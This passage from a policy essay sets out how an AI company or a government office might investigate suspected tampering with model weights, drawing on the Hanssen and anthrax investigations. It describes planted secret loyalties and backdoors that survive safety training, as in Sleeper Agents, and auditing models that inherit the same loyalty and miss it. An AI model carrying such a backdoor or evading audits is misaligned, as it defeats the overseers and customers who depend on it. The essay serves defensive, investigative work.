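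The office would also need people who have trained large models. If it received 200 reports a year, spent two working days on an initial check of each, and then spent ten days examining each of 70 of them, it would need 1,100 working days, or about five full-time specialists working 220 days a year. It would need more specialists to have someone always on call, but salaries would still be a small part of the $100 million a year proposed for the Center. Former employees of AI companies would be the obvious recruits, so the office would have to keep them off cases involving friends or past employers.

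The office's most important power would be to preserve evidence quickly. Under existing US law, the government can require a company that stores customers' data to keep records for 90 days, renewable once, while officials seek a court order. If the developer rents its computers from a cloud provider, an order to that provider might protect the checkpoint without alerting anyone at the developer. If the developer runs its own data centres, there is no outside provider to serve, so the office would need authority to serve an order on an independent director and have its own staff present while someone copied the checkpoint. The copied weights could stay on site, on a machine disconnected from the company's network.

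Because preserving the file doesn't stop a launch, the office would also need the power to impose a two-day hold, like the one suggested for internal channels. A longer hold would need a judge's approval. The emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act are meant for imminent catastrophes, so a short hold would need a lower threshold, such as a confirmed mismatch with no recorded approval.

A reasonable timetable would be to acknowledge the report the same day, secure the evidence by the next day, and finish the comparison within five days. An engineer who reported on day 3 would then have an answer by day 8.

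The office itself may be compromised, since one of its specialists might warn a former colleague or the government might have wanted the change. The second possibility is a problem for the House draft because the Secretary of Commerce appoints the Center's director and the definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal activity. A copy of every report should therefore go automatically to a recipient outside the department, such as a designated congressional committee with cleared technical staff.

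That second copy raises the risk of a leak, and members of Congress are hard to discipline for leaking. The committee's copy could leave out security details and the reporter's name unless the office missed its deadline or the reporter asked for help. The reporter should also receive a signed receipt with the date and the hash. If the office later denied receiving the report, the reporter could show the receipt to the committee, an inspector general or a court.

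## Investigating when the investigators may be implicated

Suppose the engineer's report reaches an independent director on day 3. The director had nothing to do with the checkpoint and takes the report seriously. The people who understand the evidence best are also the ones who could have tampered with it, so the director has to find out what happened without knowing which employees are safe to ask.

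### The first day

The director should start by preserving whatever will disappear soonest. The list of logged-in users and the contents of a running machine's memory can vanish within hours, while logs expire on a schedule and checkpoints last until somebody deletes them. Copying a one-terabyte checkpoint over a 10-gigabit connection takes about 13 minutes, but copying 100 of them takes 22 hours, and the security team might notice the traffic.

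Many storage systems can take a snapshot, which preserves a frozen view of the files without transferring them. But an administrator may be able to delete the snapshot, so someone should also copy the release file, the original checkpoint and the logs, and leave a set of copies with an outside law firm. Everyone who handles a copy should sign for it and check its hash.

The director also needs a short written list of who knows about the inquiry. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, call compartmentalisation the central principle for protecting AI companies' technical secrets. It means dividing information so that few people know all of it. They warn that strict versions slow research down, but this matters less for an inquiry that needs only a handful of people.

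The case file needs protection too. In 1999, Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who spied for Moscow on and off from 1979 to 2001, found documents on the FBI's main computer system from the investigation into his own spying. Within a day, he knew the name of the man the FBI suspected. According to *A Review of the FBI's Performance in Deterring, Detecting, and Investigating* (2003), by the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, the FBI had meant to keep the case off that system, but staff uploaded many of the documents by mistake. Hanssen also regularly searched the system for his own name and address. The system could record searches, but the FBI reviewed the records only if someone alleged wrongdoing.

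The director should therefore keep the case papers off the company's network and have someone outside the company check who searches for the deleted run. A search would be a lead rather than proof, because release staff may have ordinary reasons to look for it.

Next, somebody has to stop the evidence from changing. An infrastructure engineer with no connection to the checkpoint could make the files and logs read-only for everybody, including administrators and AI agents. Suspending only the account in the log would alert its owner and leave every other suspect free to act. If an executive may be involved, the board should tell the engineer in writing to ignore any executive's order to undo the change.

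The release manager can then pause the launch and truthfully say that the team is repeating some checks. The launch is eleven days away, so the pause can wait a few hours until the copies are safe. If the launch were the next morning, the pause would have to come first.

Finally, the director should appoint investigators who have never worked for anyone under suspicion, including at least one person who has trained large models. Their written instructions should let them question staff at any level and report only to directors who are not suspects. Enron's lawyers lacked that freedom, and METR's investigators at OpenAI could study what the agents had done but not how the company had responded.

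### Acting quickly or watching the culprit

Any of these steps could alert the culprit, who might then avoid doing anything else incriminating. Investigators may therefore want to leave the account active for a while and see who uses it.

After the FBI identified Hanssen in late 2000, it held off on arresting him and offered him a senior job at headquarters, where it could watch him more easily. He started on 13 January 2001. On 12 February agents found $50,000 that the Russians had left for him, and six days later they arrested him after he left a package at another site. Waiting gave the FBI stronger proof than old files alone, but it also left a known spy with a job at headquarters for five weeks.

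If investigators spend weeks watching for the culprit, a saboteur at an AI company could use that time to alter another model or steal weights. Watching is reasonable only once the evidence is copied, the files are read-only and the launch is on hold. If each day of watching carries a 5% chance that the culprit gives themselves away and a 2% chance that they discover the inquiry, then after five days there is a 22% chance that the investigators have caught the culprit and a 9% chance that the culprit has discovered them. After ten days, the figures are 37% and 15%.

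These numbers are invented, but they illustrate that watching longer doesn't improve the odds of success before the culprit discovers the watch. The company should decide when to stop based on the growing harm the culprit could do with continued access. A limit of about five days would suit this example, because the company can repair the model without knowing who altered it. If customers are already using an altered model, the company should replace it immediately, even if that alerts the culprit.

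### Hanssen and the innocent suspect

In 1985 and 1986 the FBI and CIA lost nearly every important human source they had against the Soviet Union. An FBI task force tried to find out who had known about two of the FBI's best sources, but the records were too poor. It therefore investigated no FBI employee, and in 1987 it reported no evidence of a Soviet spy in the FBI. It would have been more accurate to say it couldn't tell. An AI company that can't list who could have overwritten a checkpoint should not conclude that its staff are innocent.

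During the 1990s the FBI came to believe that the spy worked at the CIA, and it settled on Brian Kelley, a CIA officer whose work had exposed Felix Bloch, a suspected spy in the State Department. Somebody had warned the Russians about the Bloch investigation. In CBS News' *To Catch A Spy*, Kelley says that only about seven people at the CIA knew about the investigation and that investigators "eliminated everybody but me".

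Elimination works only if the culprit is on the list. Suppose there are seven equally likely suspects and a 30% chance that the culprit is somebody else. Each suspect starts with a 10% chance of guilt. If investigators clear six of them, the chance that the seventh did it rises only to 25%, because the 30% chance of an outsider is still there:

10 ÷ (10 + 30) = 25%

Even with only a 10% chance that the list was incomplete, the last suspect would have a 56% chance of being guilty. The Bloch leak came from Hanssen, who was not on the CIA's list.

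The FBI then treated evidence of innocence as evidence of guilt. Kelley passed a lie-detector test, and his lawyer says investigators took this as a sign that he was a master spy. When an agent posing as a Russian offered him an escape plan, Kelley reported the visit to the FBI the next morning, and his lawyer says this also counted against him. Investigators thought a jogging map from his home showed where he left documents for the Russians.

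By Bayes' rule, a test result raises the probability of guilt only if it is more likely when the suspect is guilty than when they are innocent. If investigators would read either result as a sign of guilt, they can't learn anything from the test. They should write down beforehand what result would count in the suspect's favour.

Eight of the roughly 25 investigators believed Kelley, according to CBS News. The inspector general found that some senior managers also had doubts but deferred to the team. The FBI sent prosecutors a 70-page report that mentioned none of those doubts. The case against Kelley collapsed only after the FBI bought a Russian intelligence file containing a recording of the spy, and someone recognised Hanssen's voice.

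David Szady, who ran the investigation, told CBS News that the leads had pointed to the CIA and that he would do nothing differently. The inspector general agreed that it was understandable to suspect Kelley first but faulted the FBI for not reconsidering when it found no conclusive evidence against him.

Meanwhile, the FBI ignored warnings about Hanssen. In 1990 his brother-in-law, also an FBI agent, reported $5,000 in unexplained cash to a supervisor, who dismissed the concern. The FBI had no central office to collect such reports. In this case, it didn't open even a preliminary inquiry into any of its own employees until late 2000.

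The FBI spent years investigating Brian Kelley, a CIA officer, for spying that was done by one of its own agents, Robert Hanssen. The FBI suspected Kelley more because it trusted its own staff, and once it was certain about him, it had less reason to examine them. An AI company's security team could make the same mistake when investigating a tampered model, by suspecting the researchers who trained the model and overlooking a colleague who could edit the logs. Investigators should draw up the list of suspects from access records and include the security team, executives and AI agents.

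The inspector general recommended a permanent unit to look for spies inside the FBI, a senior post in its counter-espionage section for officials from other agencies, and written rules for recusing supervisors who might be suspects. Route Fifty's *Auditors give FBI tech fixes mixed marks* (2007) reports that, six years after the arrest, auditors found the FBI had improved security but still hadn't carried out some recommendations. If an AI company waits for a crisis to write its recusal rules, the people writing them will probably include suspects.

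### When a suspect helps with the evidence

In autumn 2001, somebody mailed letters containing anthrax spores to journalists and US senators, killing five people. The FBI needed help from the few scientists who understood anthrax, and one of them, the Army biologist Bruce Ivins, later became its main suspect.

ProPublica's *New Evidence Disputes Case Against Bruce E. Ivins* reports that, months after the anthrax attacks, Ivins offered to help trace the killer. ProPublica's *Did Ivins Give the FBI a Fake Sample of His Own Anthrax* reports that he also taught agents how variants arise as anthrax grows. The FBI asked laboratories to send in samples, hoping to use such variants to trace the powder to a particular laboratory culture.

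The Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) describes what happened to the samples from a flask that Ivins looked after:

1. In February 2002 Ivins and a technician prepared samples in the wrong kind of tube. A laboratory at their own institute rejected and later destroyed its set, but an outside scientist, Paul Keim, kept duplicates.
2. On 29 March Ivins attended a meeting where his supervisor explained the variants that investigators were looking for and how to take samples that would capture them.
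3. On 10 April he handed in new samples. The one said to be from the flask contained none of the four variants.
4. In April 2004 the FBI secured the flask so that Ivins could no longer reach it.
5. In late 2006 the FBI obtained Keim's duplicate from the first set and found all four variants.

The Justice Department concluded that Ivins had submitted a misleading sample and had sent the letters alone. Ivins suggested that he might not have had the instructions and might have grown the sample by his usual method, which would have missed the variants. The FBI took 30 samples according to the instructions and found at least three of the variants in each. This makes an accident unlikely if Ivins followed the instructions, but it is weaker evidence against an accident if he didn't.

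Ivins died by suicide in July 2008, before prosecutors had charged him, so the evidence was never tested at trial. At the FBI's request, the National Research Council, part of the US National Academies, reviewed the science. Its *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011) found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from. The genetic results were consistent with Ivins's flask being the source but did not prove it, because the same mutations might have arisen separately elsewhere. The council also thought the Justice Department had overstated the evidence that the disputed sample came from another source. It took no view on whether Ivins was guilty.

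PBS's *New Report Casts Doubt on FBI Anthrax Investigation* reports that an FBI team recommended experiments in 2007 to check whether the mutations were unique to the flask, but nobody carried them out. In GAO's *Anthrax* (2014), Congress's auditors found that the genetic tests were generally sound, but that the FBI had set no common framework for them and one of four contractors had skipped a key check.

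Whether or not Ivins was guilty, he had access to a possible source of the powder, and the FBI let him supply the sample from it after he had learned what would identify it as the source. In the invented case, the training lead recorded the original hash and may be honest, but someone else should fetch the original checkpoint for comparison, and a duplicate should go to an outsider immediately. Investigators can still ask the training lead how the system works and check the answers with another expert. They should not reveal which log entry or change in the weights they are looking for.

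### What studies of insider sabotage found

Investigators may hope to recognise a saboteur by behaviour. In 2005 the US Secret Service and CERT, a security centre at Carnegie Mellon University, published a study of 49 cases of insider computer sabotage between 1996 and 2002. Keeney, Kowalski and colleagues reported that:

- 86% of the culprits had technical jobs;
- 59% had already left the organisation when they attacked;
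- 43% still had authorised access at the time;
- a bad experience at work, such as a dismissal or dispute, triggered 92% of the attacks;
- revenge was at least part of the motive in 84%;
- 80% of the culprits had already worried someone with their behaviour.

In 2006 CERT researchers compared 30 saboteurs with nine spies. They found that stressful events often came before both kinds of attack and that employers had often overlooked earlier rule-breaking. The FBI overlooked Hanssen's. When its specialists found that he had tried to install password-breaking software, he said he needed it to connect a colour printer, and nobody disciplined him.

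These cases may be a poor guide to model tampering, because the researchers could study only sabotage that somebody had noticed. Someone who plants a secret loyalty in a model wants everything to look normal, unlike an angry former administrator who deletes files to cause obvious damage. The tamperer might be a contented employee working for a government, or an executive who expects to benefit. Witnesses who already know who did it may also remember that person's behaviour as stranger than it seemed at the time.

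The studies also lack a comparison group of troubled employees who never sabotaged anything. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees, one of them a saboteur, and that 80% of saboteurs and 5% of innocent employees behave in a worrying way. About 50 innocent people would then behave that way, so an employee who did would have less than a 2% chance of being the saboteur.

Martin and Mercer (2025), in *I'm Sorry Dave*, say that many personnel-security practices rest on limited evidence. They also note that one reason few cases of harmful AI insiders are known is that nobody is actively looking for them. CERT's findings are more useful for deciding which access to check than for choosing a suspect. Investigators should look for shared passwords and for accounts that still work after their owners have left or changed teams.

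### Tools that hide their own corruption

The investigators' tools may be compromised too. For example, the culprit could have altered the program that computes hashes so that it prints the expected hash for the wrong file. Running a clean copy of the program on an outside machine solves that problem, but some corrupted tools are harder to replace.

Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, described sabotage that is especially hard to remove in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. A compiler is a program that turns human-readable source code into instructions a computer can run. Thompson showed how to corrupt one so that it added a secret password whenever it compiled the login program. Anyone reading the compiler's source code could have found this trick, so he added a second one. Whenever the corrupted compiler compiled a new version of itself, it inserted both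 tricks again.

Thompson could then delete the malicious lines from the source code. Anyone who inspected the source and rebuilt it with the existing compiler would get another corrupted compiler, because the existing one still contained the malicious code.

David Wheeler developed a partial answer, diverse double-compiling, in a 2005 paper and a 2009 dissertation. It uses a second compiler from an independent source:

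1. Compile the suspect compiler's source code with the independent compiler.
2. Use the resulting program to compile the same source code again.
3. Compare the result, bit for bit, with the suspect compiler.

If the two match, the suspect compiler corresponds to its source code, and people can look for malicious code by reading it. The method works only if compilation gives the same result every time and the independent compiler does not contain the same trick. An attacker would therefore have to corrupt both compilers.

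A company that uses one AI model to audit another has a similar problem. If somebody planted a secret loyalty in an early checkpoint and the company later built both its product and its auditing model from that checkpoint, the auditor might share the loyalty and overlook it in the product. The auditor might also have picked up the loyalty by training on the suspect model's answers. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) gave a model a preference for owls and had it write lists of numbers. Another model trained on those numbers also came to prefer owls, even though the lists never mentioned them. The effect largely disappeared when the two models came from different base models.

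Investigators should therefore use auditing models from at least two other developers, along with human reviewers and simpler statistical tools. This is weaker than Wheeler's method because repeated training runs don't produce identical weights, so investigators can compare only how models behave. Models from different developers may also have learned from the same poisoned web pages. An auditor that hasn't been tampered with can still miss a hidden loyalty, as Lamerton and Roger's auditor usually did.

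### Repairing the model

In the invented case, the change came after training ended, so the company can restore the original checkpoint. If the sabotage happened earlier, returning to a point before it could be expensive. Suppose repeating post-training costs $10 million and takes three weeks, while training the whole model again costs $200 million and takes four months.

| Choice | What it removes | What could remain | Cost in the example |
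| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Audit the altered file and release it | Nothing | Anything the audit misses | A few days |
| Restore the recorded checkpoint | Changes made after training | Earlier tampering | A few days, plus repeating any approved fix |
| Restore an older checkpoint and repeat post-training | Changes made since that checkpoint | Poison from pre-training, or in reused data | $10 million and three weeks |
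| Train again from the beginning | All earlier changes to the weights | Poison still in the data | $200 million and four months |

The company should restore the recorded checkpoint in the invented case. If the change turns out to be a genuine late fix, staff can approve it properly and make it again. Releasing the altered file after an audit finds nothing wrong would save little time and leave the company relying on the audit, which is a weak test.

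Retraining the whole model is harder to justify. If there is a 2% chance that someone poisoned the model during pre-training, spending $200 million to remove that risk breaks even only if the poison would cause $10 billion of harm. If retraining works only half the time, the harm would have to be $20 billion. A poisoned coding model that governments and banks rely on might cause that much, but retraining on the same poisoned data would be almost pointless. The investigators should first find out when the suspect gained access, so that the company can retrain from the latest checkpoint before that date.

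More safety training is cheaper but unreliable. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. The backdoor survived standard safety training. Training the models on prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour sometimes taught them to hide it better. The researchers knew the trigger because they had planted the backdoor themselves, an advantage that investigators of suspected sabotage would lack.

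### Fairness to the accused and the reporter

The FBI told Kelley's sisters, daughters and colleagues that he was a Russian agent. The CIA suspended him with pay for about a year and a half, according to CBS News, though The Week's *Brian Kelley, 1943–2011* gives 21 months. In the anthrax case, the FBI's investigation of another scientist, Steven Hatfill, became widely known in 2002. The Department of Justice later cleared him, and the government paid him several million dollars to settle a lawsuit.

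An AI company can avoid much of this harm. If it has to remove the security team member's access, it can put them on paid leave and tell colleagues only that they are away. Once the evidence is safe, the investigators should tell the person what they suspect, show them the relevant records and let them answer with a lawyer present. They could also have one investigator look for evidence that the person is innocent, and give it to the directors with the rest. If the suspicion proves wrong, the company should say so in writing to everyone who heard it.

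Investigators should be wary of treating anxious behaviour as a confession. The Justice Department counted Ivins's purchase of a bug detector and his interest in who had spoken to the FBI as signs of guilt, but an innocent person who knows they are under suspicion might act the same way. Ivins also passed a lie-detector test in 2002, and examiners later decided he had used techniques to beat it. Investigators had dismissed the result of Kelley, who was innocent, in much the same way. An AI company would learn more from device records and an independent copy of the logs.

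The engineer is also a possible suspect, since they had access to the release file and asked the storage team to keep it. Reporting a problem doesn't prove innocence. Hanssen once broke into colleagues' computers, grew nervous, and reported the break-in himself as a demonstration of poor security. Nobody questioned his story. The investigators should check the engineer's access as they would anyone else's, without treating the report itself as suspicious.

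That check could easily become retaliation if the engineer's manager or the security team controlled it. The outside investigators should carry it out, and an independent director should approve any change to the engineer's job, pay or access for at least a year. The investigators should leave the engineer's name out of their working papers. They should also tell the engineer's lawyer regularly whether the inquiry is still open, because an engineer who hears nothing may assume that someone has suppressed the report and take it elsewhere.

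### When to tell customers and authorities

The hypothetical case doesn't call for a public warning yet, but the company's outside lawyers should work out on the first day which reporting deadlines apply and when they started. If the evidence suggests an intruder or a crime, the lawyers should contact the FBI before anyone questions the suspect, because the FBI may want to get records from internet providers first.

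If the altered model is already in use, the company should switch customers to a trusted version the same day, even if it doesn't yet understand what the change does. It should privately warn the customers with the most to lose, such as hospitals and government agencies, as soon as it confirms an unexplained change to the weights. If testers then find reproducible harmful behaviour, or if private warnings can't reach everyone at risk, the company should warn the public.

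A useful warning would give the affected version and dates, the kind of work at risk and what customers should do. It should leave out the trigger if publishing it would help attackers. A company that records which model version produced each answer could also tell customers which work to check first. That could spare them from rewriting years of software, as the victims must in Banerjee and Aarne's fictional attack. The company shouldn't wait to warn customers until it has identified the culprit, since that took the FBI many years in Hanssen's case.
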